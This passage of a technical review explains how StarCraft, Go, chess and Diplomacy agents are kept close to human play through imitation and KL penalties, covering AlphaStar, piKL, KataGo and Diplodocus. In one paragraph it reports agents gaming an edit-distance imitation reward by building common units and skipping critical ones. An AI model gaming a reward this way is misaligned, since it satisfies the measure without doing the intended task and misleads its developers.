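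Vinyals and colleagues do not report how human-like this play was. They give no move-prediction accuracy or KL divergence from the clone for the final agents, and no blind judgements by experts. The human opponents did not know whom they were facing, so their games could have served as a rough blind test, but the researchers report only the results.

The best evidence of change is the mix of units the agents built. The clones could build every unit in the game and varied from game to game. During league training, the main agents' mix changed steadily, while the exploiters quickly tried many mixes. The study does not compare the final mix with that of human players, so the change could have been toward or away from strong human play.

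*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) later counted the units in the published games AlphaStar played against people. In Zerg-versus-Zerg games, AlphaStar built only four kinds of fighting unit, though it built a few others against the other races. It seems to have lost whole strategies, which a penalty on single actions can miss. The narrow range may also be good play, since winning Zerg games may not require much variety. The number of games was also small.

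Professional players who commented for DeepMind noticed both familiar and unfamiliar play. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called AlphaStar's style "unimaginably unusual", while Dario "TLO" Wünsch said playing against it felt like a real game of StarCraft. Both knew they were judging a program, and Wünsch was an author of the study.

AlphaStar stayed closer to human habits in how it used the controls. It could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and could target places outside its camera view more precisely than people can. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these advantages "because of the human prior". That explanation is plausible, since people never make such moves and the clone would have given those moves little probability. But the evidence is Wünsch's impression of the games, and the developers did not test an equally strong agent trained without the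 human data. AlphaStar also made fewer actions per minute on average than its human opponents, but the developers had capped its speed.

### What later StarCraft agents kept

Han and colleagues rebuilt much of AlphaStar, for Zerg only, with far less computing power. They kept the cloning, the rewards for following z and a KL penalty toward the clone, though they applied the penalty only in the first four minutes of each game. They measured drift directly, as the edit distance between the build order in z and the one the agent carried out.

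This distance fell during imitation and rose again during reinforcement learning, despite the penalty and the rewards. When Han and colleagues turned on the rewards for following z in every game, the build orders stopped drifting, but the agent improved much more slowly, so they went back to using the rewards in 25% of games. The experiment lasted only two days and chose opponents in a simpler way, but it shows that the anchor settings that made AlphaStar strong can allow measurable drift, even in the opening minutes, where the penalty applied.

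The human data did not guarantee variety either. When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league on a smaller budget, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, in several attempts. They then added more human knowledge by training six extra clones on games featuring particular units or strategies, starting some exploiters from these clones, and writing rules for a few critical decisions. Even then, changing z eventually had little effect on what the main agent did.

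In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) used the same ingredients for a Terran agent and stated that the KL penalty was there to prevent the policy from "deviating from humans". Before reinforcement learning, they compared 400 of the clone's games with 400 human games and found similar numbers of workers and key buildings. They did not repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning, but other evidence points to drift. The agent's average speed rose from 250 to about 400 actions per minute during training, which is still comparable to top players. In a live match, the agent used a mass of landed Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground, to beat a professional. People rarely used this strategy before the match, and some players have since copied it.

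A smaller project compared training with and without a KL penalty. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports that an agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning but no penalty was the least stable of three versions and trained properly only against the game's easy opponents. It also developed the most unusual strategy, which the report tentatively attributes to the missing penalty.

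Rewards for imitating people can also go wrong. In their 2023 paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues found that agents could score well on an edit-distance reward by building the common units in a human plan and skipping the critical ones. For some exploiters, they replaced it with a reward that stopped at the first mistake and added an imitation loss to teach the missing step. AlphaStar's training data included years of human games, but they point out that Grandmaster players had still easily beaten it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers.

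Later developers changed AlphaStar's practice of resetting exploiters to the clone more than any other part of its recipe. As the main agents grew stronger, new exploiters starting from human play took longer and longer to catch up. Wang and colleagues therefore started some exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a chosen human plan. Huang and colleagues did the same for exploiters that refined strategies the main agent already played well. They still started exploiters from the clone to teach them human strategies that the main agent had failed to follow.

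## piKL: search penalised for leaving human play

AlphaStar's developers penalised their agent for leaving human play because this made it stronger. Jacob and colleagues, mostly at Meta AI and MIT, used the same kind of penalty in piKL, a method for building agents that are strong and also play like people. AlphaStar's penalty shaped a network during training, whereas piKL's applies while the program searches for its next move. The anchor policy τ is again a clone of human play.

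### The objective and its solution

Suppose for now that the program already has a value Q(a) for each available action, which is the average reward it expects from taking that action. piKL looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

The weight λ sets how much extra reward the agent needs in return for each nat of divergence.

The solution is

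π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives Q(a) = λ · ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · ln Z. Put this in place of Q(a) in the objective. The terms containing τ cancel, leaving

λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*).

Only the KL term depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the objective is highest there.

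For example, a position might have three legal moves, which people choose with probabilities τ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). If the moves' values are Q = (0.40, 0.45, 0.60), the third move is the best, but people play it only 5% of the time.

| λ | Policy | KL(policy‖anchor), nats | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.425 |
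| 0.1 | 0.47, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.464 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.600 |

At λ = 1 the values have little effect on the move probabilities, because they differ by only 0.2. At λ = 0.01 the first two moves together keep less than two millionths of the probability. The useful range lies between these settings and depends on the scale of the rewards, so a λ chosen for one game is a poor guide to the right λ for another.

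Comparing two actions shows what the penalty does to each kind of drift:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

If two actions have equal value, the exponential is 1 and they keep their human proportions, whatever the value of λ. So as long as the values are fixed, the penalty rules out convention drift. Reward-driven drift remains possible, but a rare action needs a higher value than a common one to become equally likely. The third move in the example starts out 14 times less likely than the first, so it needs an advantage of λ · ln 14 to match it. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.26, and its actual advantage is 0.20, so it remains less likely. A one-in-10,000 move, like the one AlphaGo is said to have played against Lee Sedol, would need an advantage of about 9.2λ to become as likely as a move that people play almost every time.

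An action with zero anchor probability can never be chosen, however valuable it is, because zero times any exponential is zero. Neural networks usually give every legal move at least a tiny probability, but a program that considers only the anchor's most likely actions, as the Diplomacy agents below do, sets the probability of all other actions to zero.

### piKL-hedge, for simultaneous moves

In the driving game, the value of going right depends on what the other driver does, and the other driver is choosing at the same moment. Diplomacy has the same structure with seven players. AlphaGo's kind of tree search does not work properly in such games, so Jacob and colleagues adapted an older algorithm called Hedge. Hedge plays the same round over and over in simulation and shifts probability toward the actions that would have done well. The adapted version, piKL-hedge, also pulls each player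 toward an anchor. Each player runs these steps:

1. Set a round counter t to 0, and set a running total CV(a) to 0 for every action a.
2. Add 1 to t.
3. Compute the policy for this round, π_t(a) ∝ exp[ (η · CV(a) + tλη · ln τ(a)) / (1 + tλη) ], where η is a learning rate.
4. Draw an action from π_t while the other players draw theirs.
5. For every action a, including those not drawn, add to CV(a) the reward that a would have earned against the other players' actions.
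6. Go back to step 2. After the last round, output the average of all the policies π_t.

Step 3 is easier to read after dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by tη, which is close to how Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write it in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The exponent becomes

(CV(a)/t + λ · ln τ(a)) / (1/(tη) + λ).

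CV(a)/t is very nearly the action's average reward so far, and 1/(tη) shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. The policy therefore approaches τ · exp(Q/λ), the same solution as before, with average rewards in place of fixed values.

That difference matters for conventions. Suppose both drivers have a human anchor of 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. If λ = 1, the only policy that is a best response to itself under the penalty is to go right about 96% of the time. If λ = 0.1, almost always going right and almost always going left are both stable. Against a partner who nearly always goes left, left is worth almost 1 more than right. Dividing that by 0.1 gives an exponent of almost 10, which multiplies the odds of going left by about e¹⁰, or 22,000, and far outweighs the anchor's nine-to-one preference for right. The stable policy of going left disappears once λ is above about 0.18.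 The anchor still tilts the early rounds toward the right, but a small λ does not guarantee that the players end up with the human convention.

Jacob and colleagues proved that, in games with any number of players, piKL-hedge's long-run divergence from the anchor, KL(policy‖anchor), is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. This bound is loose. In the three-move example, D is 0.2, so at λ = 0.1 the bound is 2 nats, while the actual divergence was 0.24 nats.

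piKL's convergence theorem shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach an equilibrium of the penalised game, in which neither player can increase its reward minus its penalty by changing policy alone. A player might still increase its reward before the penalty by switching, but by at most λβ, where β = ln(1/τ) and τ is the probability of the anchor's least likely action. With τ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.3. The paper's introduction states the equilibrium result without restricting it to two players, but the proof does not extend to Diplomacy. With seven players, the theory guarantees only that no player would have done better on average, penalties included, by using one fixed policy throughout against the actions the others sampled.

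If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge converges toward a quantal response equilibrium, a model from economics in which imperfect players make large mistakes less often than small ones. With an anchor based on human play, piKL also accounts for people finding some mistakes more tempting than others that are equally bad.

### Tree search already contains a KL penalty

Penalised search in chess and Go did not require a new algorithm, because the search used by AlphaGo and AlphaZero already comes close to solving a penalised objective. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, although the search formula had originally been designed by hand.

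As in AlphaGo, the search adds to Q(a) a bonus of c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)), where P is the prior, n(a) counts the visits to the move and N all visits. Let π̂(a) be the move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for each of the |A| legal moves. The bonus is then equal to λ_N · P(a)/π̂(a), with

λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N).

Now consider the objective

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(P‖π).

The objective's slope with respect to π(a) is Q(a) + λ_N · P(a)/π(a), which is the search's selection rule. Each simulation therefore goes to the move where an extra visit raises the objective fastest, and the shares of visits move toward the values that maximise it. If P is a clone of human play, the objective penalises the search for leaving human play. λ_N falls roughly as c/√N, so the prior loses influence at that rate as the search gets longer.

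The preprint by Jacob and colleagues prints this objective with a plus sign in front of the KL term, which would reward the search for moving away from human play. This is a misprint, because Grill and colleagues have a minus sign and Jacob and colleagues say in their abstract that the algorithms penalise KL divergence. The preprint's main text also has λ growing with √N, but the formula in its appendix has λ shrinking, which agrees with the original result.

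The search uses KL(anchor‖policy), the opposite direction to piKL-hedge, and its solution has a different shape:

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-move example, λ = 0.1 gives (0.33, 0.16, 0.51), so the strong third move gets twice the probability it had under piKL. At λ = 0.01 the result is (0.03, 0.02, 0.95). The two common human moves keep 5% between them here, but almost nothing under piKL, as one would expect from forward KL. Equally good moves keep their human proportions under either version. Jacob and colleagues chose their direction because it made the theory and the programming easier.

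### Chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a set of networks that McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained purely by imitation. Each Maia network learned from about 10 million games on the website Lichess between players in one narrow rating band, such as 1900 to 1999 for Maia1900. For Go, Jacob's team trained their own imitation network on about 73,000 professional games. They then added a short tree search of 50 simulations to each network and varied c, which sets the strength of the anchoring.

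The table gives the accuracy in predicting human moves and the win rate against the same network without search. The λ values come from the appendix formula for a 50-simulation search, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1.

| c | Approximate λ | Maia1900 accuracy | Maia1900 win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
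| 5 | 0.7 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Going from no search to c = 2 makes the programs much stronger and also better at predicting human moves. The gains in accuracy are small, at 1.1 percentage points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but the standard error is only about 0.1. Strength trades off against resemblance to people only when c is lowered further, and by c = 0.5 both programs predict human moves less well than their clones do.

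Jacob and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the human's move. Lower is better. It fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 at c = 2, and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go at c = 5. They computed the smooth policy from the penalised objective instead of using visit counts, because a short search sometimes gives the human's move no visits, which would make the cross-entropy infinite. The improvement therefore extends beyond the top choice to the whole distribution of moves.

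An earlier study by the Maia group had found the opposite, that adding tree search made Maia's predictions significantly worse. That study used the settings of a standard chess engine, which are tuned for winning. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the different range of settings they used.

Strong programs trained without human data are much further from human play. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. The versions ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level and predicted about 35%, 43% and 43% of the professional moves. These figures are well below the 49–51% that Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaGo Zero, though on a different set of games.

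### Why some search makes play more human

A clone picks its move in a single pass through a network. Chess players also look ahead and reject moves that seem natural but lose a piece two turns later. The clone may still favour such a move because people often play moves of that type. A short search finds the loss and lowers the move's value. Moves of similar value keep the proportions they have in human play, so the search removes the blunder and keeps most of the human style.

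If this is the reason, search should help most with players who calculate more, and several results in the same paper fit that prediction:

- Search added at most 0.2 percentage points to the accuracy of Maia1100, which imitates weak players, 0.5 points for Maia1500 and 1.1 for Maia1900.
- The best setting moved from c = 5 for the two weaker networks to c = 2 for the strongest, so predicting better players took a lighter anchor and more attention to small differences in value.
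- For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player. In games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move it was 2.2 points, though with a standard error of about 0.6.
- Each network's gain was larger still for players rated *above* the band it had learned from.

Maia1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games, where those people have little time to calculate either. Search at c = 2 wins 88% of games against the raw network, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 points, so it could plausibly close much of the gap. Jacob and colleagues did not test this against human players. The weakest Maia networks, however, are stronger than the people they imitate if they usually play their most probable move, because individual players make different mistakes and these average out.

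Search may also help because averaging the network's judgement over 50 positions could correct some of its random errors, even if the process did not resemble human thinking at all. But that would not obviously help more in slow games than in fast ones.

Giving the search's values too much weight makes play less human because the search acts on differences too small for people to see. At λ = 0.07, a gain of four percentage points in the chance of winning can outweigh a clear human preference for another move. A person may not notice a gain that small, and a search of only 50 simulations may have misestimated it.

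### KataGo's human-style settings

KataGo now includes a piKL setting. David Wu, KataGo's main author, was also a main author of the piKL paper. In July 2024 the project released a separate network that, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, learned to predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods. Users can set it to imitate, for example, a 5-kyu amateur or a professional from 1900.

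For plain imitation of a rank, KataGo's documentation recommends drawing each move at random from the human network's probabilities, without piKL or any other search. This is behavioural cloning, and the documentation describes it as the closest match to human play up to the middle or high dan ranks (strong amateurs). Above that, the raw network starts to play more weakly than the people it imitates, as Maia does.

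To get human-style play at a higher level, the documentation recommends choosing each move with probability proportional to

humanPrior · exp(utility / 0.5).

This is the piKL solution with λ = 0.5, where λ is KataGo's humanSLChosenMovePiklLambda parameter. A move that lowers utility by 0.5, or roughly 25 percentage points of winning chance, keeps about 37% of the weight it would otherwise have had. So this setting suppresses large blunders and has little effect on small inaccuracies.

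KataGo's version can get its values from a search with its ordinary self-play network and apply the human prior only when it picks the final move. In their experiments with Maia, Jacob and colleagues used human-trained networks for both the prior and the values. KataGo's values are therefore more accurate, but may reflect continuations that no human would find. Its documentation suggests using about half the search on likely human moves, so that each has a reliable value, and users have to find the exact settings by experiment. It gives no figures for how well the resulting moves match those of strong players.

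The human network's imitation of human play can be improved. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves in Go?*, Hsueh and Ikeda compared ways of turning its probabilities into moves. An intermediate method came closer to the intended playing strength than the two usual ones, which are always playing the most probable move and sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities. They also made the play more human-like by adjusting the probabilities to account for each move's distance from the previous one. A program anchored to the unadjusted network would inherit any errors that this adjustment corrected.

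### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a harder test because it combines conflict with cooperation. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, and the rules make it hard to win without this help. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. A player wins outright by controlling 18 centres. If the game is drawn, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equally strong players would each average 14.3%.

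Jacob and colleagues built an agent that looks one turn ahead. A clone of human play proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and a value network trained on human games estimates how each combination would turn out. The agent then runs 512 rounds of piKL-hedge on the game restricted to these orders, with the clone as the anchor for all seven players, and plays from the resulting policy. For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent with ordinary Hedge and with regret matching, another standard algorithm, neither of which has an anchor.

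The experiments measured how often each agent predicted the order a human gave to a unit in 226 held-out games, and how well it scored in 700 games against six copies of the clone.

| Agent | Predicting human orders | Score against six clones |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | High | Low |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | About the same as the clone | 1.4 times the clone's |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | About 6% better than search without an anchor | About 5% better than search without an anchor |
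| Hedge or regret matching | Low | High |

At λ = 0.1 the agent became much stronger with no loss of accuracy. But unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people's moves better than the clone did. The search looked only one turn ahead, which may not capture much of the planning that Diplomacy players do.

Hedge and regret matching were also limited to orders to which the clone assigned high probability, and they used the same human-trained value network, but they still predicted people's choices poorly. Limiting an agent to plausible human actions is therefore not enough to make it choose among them as people do.

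The result at λ = 0.001 is more surprising, because the penalised agent won more than the unpenalised ones. With λ this small, the anchor has a strong effect only where actions differ in value by a few thousandths of the total score. It still improved accuracy, which suggests that some of the unpenalised agents' departures from human play gained them almost nothing. The score probably improved because the agent predicted the other players better. An agent using ordinary Hedge assumes that its opponents also maximise reward without any human habits, whereas one using piKL-hedge assumes that they share its human anchor. The piKL-hedge assumption is closer to the truth when the opponents are six clones of human players.

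That test favours the anchored agent, since its opponents play the anchor policy. Jacob and colleagues therefore also ran games whose seven players were drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some not. piKL-hedge with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, regret matching with the same networks 31.3%, and the clone 7.9%. The first two figures each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead over regret matching could be due to chance. piKL-hedge also did well against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had reached human-level play. It scored 16.6%, or 20.3% when given SearchBot's larger search budget.

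## Diplomacy: self-play with and without a human anchor

Jacob and colleagues trained the networks in their Diplomacy agents entirely on human game records, and only the search was new. Self-play might make such networks much stronger, as it did in Go. But Diplomacy players also have to cooperate, and self-play gives an agent no practice with human partners. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried self-play in no-press Diplomacy starting from random networks, starting from human clones, and with a human anchor throughout training.

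### Why self-play can miss human conventions

In no-press Diplomacy, a unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich. All units are equally strong, so neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France takes Burgundy, unless Italy cuts off that support by attacking Marseille.

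A support order works only if it matches the move that the other unit makes. This is easy when one player writes both orders, but two allied countries that cannot talk have to guess which of them will attack, which will support, and where. Several plans may work equally well if both players choose the same one. Human players have habits that help them guess, and also use orders as signals, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance.

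Diplomacy is zero-sum in the sense that the seven players' scores always add up to the same total. But two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so the guarantee that makes unusual play safe in Go does not apply. Six-player poker lacks that guarantee too, yet a program trained by self-play has beaten human experts at it. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker forbids collusion and often comes down to two players after the others fold early, whereas alliances are crucial in Diplomacy.

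### A coordination game with a penalty

In the driving game, a weak piKL penalty left both the human convention and its opposite stable. A similar game shows how the outcome then depends on where the players start. Suppose two allies can attack a third country from the left or the right. They score 1 if both choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and people choose left 5% of the time.

Now apply the piKL penalty to both players. If the partner goes left with probability p, going left is worth p and going right is worth 1 − p. The piKL solution then makes the odds of going left

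(0.05/0.95) · exp((2p − 1)/λ).

The pair is in equilibrium when these odds equal p/(1 − p), because each player's best policy is then the one the partner is already using. When λ is small, three values of p satisfy this condition. One is close to 0 (both go right), one is close to 1 (both go left), and the third is a tipping point between them. Players who keep adjusting to each other end up on the left if both start above the tipping point, and on the right if both start below it.

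| λ | Chance of left in the "right" equilibrium | Tipping point | Chance of left in the "left" equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Almost 0 | 0.58 | Almost 1 |
| 0.10 | Almost 0 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 0.15 | Below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | Below 0.001 | None | None |

The "left" equilibrium disappears when it meets the tipping point. Where they meet, the logarithms of the condition's two sides have the same slope in p, so λ = 2p(1 − p). Solving this together with the condition gives p ≈ 0.91 and λ ≈ 0.16. When λ is below that value, the penalty makes the left convention harder to reach, but the outcome still depends on where the players start.

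A pair that starts from the human policy is well below the tipping point and goes right at any λ, so human initialisation is enough by itself in this game. It is less reliable in Diplomacy, which has a huge number of linked choices, and where what a network learns in one position also changes its behaviour in others. A choice on which people split 55 to 45 starts close to the tipping point, and a small error in the estimated values could push it over. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

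### Two early self-play agents

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained DipNet to imitate human players, using more than 150,000 human games. They then trained a copy of it by self-play, with rewards for gaining supply centres and for the final result. They describe no penalty for diverging from DipNet's play.

Self-play changed how the agent cooperated. The researchers counted how many of its support orders went to another country's units, and how many of those were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without the support.

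| Games among | Supports given to other countries | Share of these that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Copies of the clone | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Copies of the self-play agent | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the agent offered help more often, which was closer to human behaviour, but its help was about half as likely to matter. The share of all supports that effectively helped another country, found by multiplying the two columns, was about 1.1% for people, 0.75% for the clone and 0.48% for the self-play agent. Paquette and colleagues compare this decline with earlier findings that simple reinforcement learning fails to learn cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. On that reading, the agents were losing the ability to cooperate more than they were adopting a different convention for cooperating.

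The agent's strength among clones hardly changed. In a 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues summarise it as playing worse than before against imitation agents, but the published scores do not clearly support this. When Anthony and colleagues tested the same agents, the self-play agent scored 15.1% against six copies of DipNet, and DipNet itself scored 14.2%. (Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.)

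Anthony and colleagues made the first clear gains from reinforcement learning in Diplomacy, and they kept drawing on human play throughout training. At each turn their program sampled possible moves, half from the original network trained to imitate humans and half from a more recent network. It estimated how well each move would do against the other players' likely moves and chose the best. A new network then learned to imitate these choices, and the cycle repeated. They describe the source of the candidate moves as both a regulariser and a guide to exploration. Bakhtin and colleagues later described the method as an attempt to reduce drift from human conventions.

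It was only partly successful. The strongest variant, FPPI-2, scored 22.4% against six copies of another variant, FPPI-1, which scored 4.5% in the reverse match. Yet against six copies of DipNet, the weaker FPPI-1 scored 26.4% and FPPI-2 only 19.4%. During training, scores against a mixture of self-play agents kept rising, while scores against DipNet rose quickly and then levelled off. Some of what the agents learned was evidently useful only against others like themselves. That could include conventions and ways of countering tactics that self-play agents favour.

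### DORA: self-play from scratch

An agent trained without human data gives a cleaner test. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced DORA, which started from randomly initialized networks. A player can have more than 10²⁰ legal sets of orders in a turn, so DORA needed help finding good ones.

One network proposes sets of orders for each player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. The program uses these to compute an approximate equilibrium for the current turn with regret matching, the unanchored algorithm that Jacob and colleagues also used as a comparison. To look for better orders, it takes a promising set, picks a spot on the map and randomly changes the orders of the units around it. If a changed set would do noticeably better against the equilibrium, the program adds it to the options and recomputes the equilibrium. Both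 networks learn from the results.

The researchers first trained DORA, without any human games, on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant that uses the same map and rules. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on the website webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it. They could practise against it beforehand, but none had a winning record. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own randomised choices. It was stronger than top humans in the two-player game but still far from perfect, since an opponent trained specifically to beat it scored 90.5%.

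The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier program that combines human-trained networks with search, and DNVI-NPU, a self-play agent that started from a network trained to imitate human players.

| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six DNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
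| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot is almost helpless against six copies of DORA, and DORA does slightly worse than average against six SearchBots. An agent's success in Diplomacy depends heavily on who the other players are, so these lopsided results don't suggest that DORA is much the better player, as they would in a two-player zero-sum game.

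Differences in skill could explain some of these figures, because one weak player among six strong ones would also do badly. But skill less easily explains the results of two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed. One run scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% in the reverse match. If one run had been stronger, it should have scored above 14.3%. Both scored well below that, which suggests that each had settled on its own way of playing and could not fit in with the other's. AlphaZero's chess runs, by contrast, were very similar to one another. We would expect this difference if convention drift matters in Diplomacy and mostly does not in chess.

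### Starting from human play

DNVI (deep Nash value iteration) uses the same kind of self-play as DORA, but its networks start as clones of human play, so it tests whether a human starting point is enough. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), the variant in the table above. During its training games, the original clone always proposed the moves, so self-play could only choose among moves the clone considered plausible. They also trained a new proposal network on the results, but used it only after training had finished.

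Both agents became less effective against human-like opponents as training went on:

| Agent | Training updates | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained networks with search, no self-play | – | 48.1% | 13.9% |
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
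| DORA (random start) | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

The human starting point helped. DNVI did better than DORA against both opponents, and against SearchBot it also did better than the same kind of search without self-play. But against six plain clones, self-play had already lowered its score by more than a third compared with human-trained networks using search alone, and further training lowered it again.

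The standard errors are about 2 to 2.5 percentage points, so DNVI's decline against SearchBot could be chance. DNVI-NPU's declines are larger, at 8 and 10 points, and more surprising, because every move in its training games came from the clone's proposals. As with the unpenalised search of Jacob and colleagues, an agent limited to plausible human moves can still choose among them in ways that people would not. In most positions the proposals contain many combinations, and nothing in self-play favours the ones that human allies would expect.

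Some of the drift was useful, though. When the researchers had DNVI-NPU use the clone's proposals in test games as well, its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% to 25.7%. The trained network had therefore learned to propose moves that worked better than the human ones, even against human-like opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the trained proposals made the agent stronger, but that using them during self-play let it diverge too easily from human-compatible play. They left combining this strength with human compatibility to future work.

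### Diplodocus: a human anchor throughout training

In 2022, most of the same team, joined by Jacob and others, built an agent called Diplodocus to address this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues kept DORA's training method, started from human clones as in DNVI, and replaced regret matching with a version of piKL. The anchor was a clone trained on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of players rated in the top half.

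#### A range of λ values

The new version, DiL-piKL, replaces piKL's single λ with a probability distribution over several values. In every round of the search, each player draws a λ from this distribution and follows the piKL policy for that value. A player with a high λ acts much like the clone, and one with a low λ mostly plays for points. The search thus assumes that players vary in their λ and don't know each other's.

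The mixture gives bad moves a more realistic chance of being played than a single λ does. Suppose people find two moves equally natural, but one is worth 0.05 less. piKL plays the worse move 38% of the time with λ = 0.1 and less than 1% of the time with λ = 0.01, so an equal mixture of the two settings plays it 19% of the time. A single λ of about 0.035 would also give 19%. But if the gap grows to 0.20, the single λ plays the worse move only 0.3% of the time, while the mixture plays it 6% of the time. A mixed population can therefore contain players who see small differences in value and others who sometimes make serious mistakes.

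#### The training loop

The self-play loop then works as follows:

1. In each position, the proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. DiL-piKL runs for 256 rounds on these options, with the human clone as the anchor for all seven players.
3. The program makes a move for each player, using a λ drawn at random from the distribution. It sometimes tries a random option instead.
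4. The value network learns to predict the value that the search assigned to the position.
5. The proposal network learns to predict the search's policy for a randomly chosen λ.
6. The updated networks generate the next games, and the anchor and the distribution of λ stay the same.

The penalty applies only during the search, and the networks learn to reproduce its results. Because the proposal network learns from searches with both high and low values of λ, it keeps suggesting human-like moves as well as stronger ones. The value network also trains on positions that arise when human-like players and strong players play each other. Bakhtin and colleagues found that with this added variety they no longer needed DORA's random changes to discover new moves.

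They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ drawn from 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with λ drawn from 0.01 and 0.1. These values are all below the coordination game's threshold of 0.16, but in that game the players' whole score depended on one choice, and the threshold shrinks in proportion to the stakes. If matching an ally's order were worth 0.05 of the total score, the unwanted convention would disappear at λ ≈ 0.008, which is below both of Diplodocus-High's values. The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration, since the importance of a single order varies widely.

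#### Modelling human-like players, playing to win

When Diplodocus searches for a move during a game, it models every player, including itself, as having a λ drawn from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so the anchor has almost no direct influence on that choice.

The coordination game shows why this can still produce human-compatible play. A partner with λ = 1 goes right about 98% of the time. Against that partner, going right is worth 0.98 and going left is worth 0.02, so even an agent with no penalty will go right. The agent follows the human convention because its partner usually does. The same agent can make a strange move when that move is better against human-like players.

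On the first turn, the search instead assumes λ values between 0.01 and about 0.3, and the agent plays with λ = 0.01. These settings are meant to produce more varied openings, closer to the ones people use.

### Drift and strength during training

Bakhtin and colleagues tracked the strength of several agents through training by their average score against six copies of HedgeBot, an agent that combines human-trained networks with unpenalised search. They also tracked how closely the agents resembled people, using the proposal network's accuracy in predicting moves from about 630 held-out human games. All the agents used the same search settings in the strength test, so the differences in score came from how the networks were trained.

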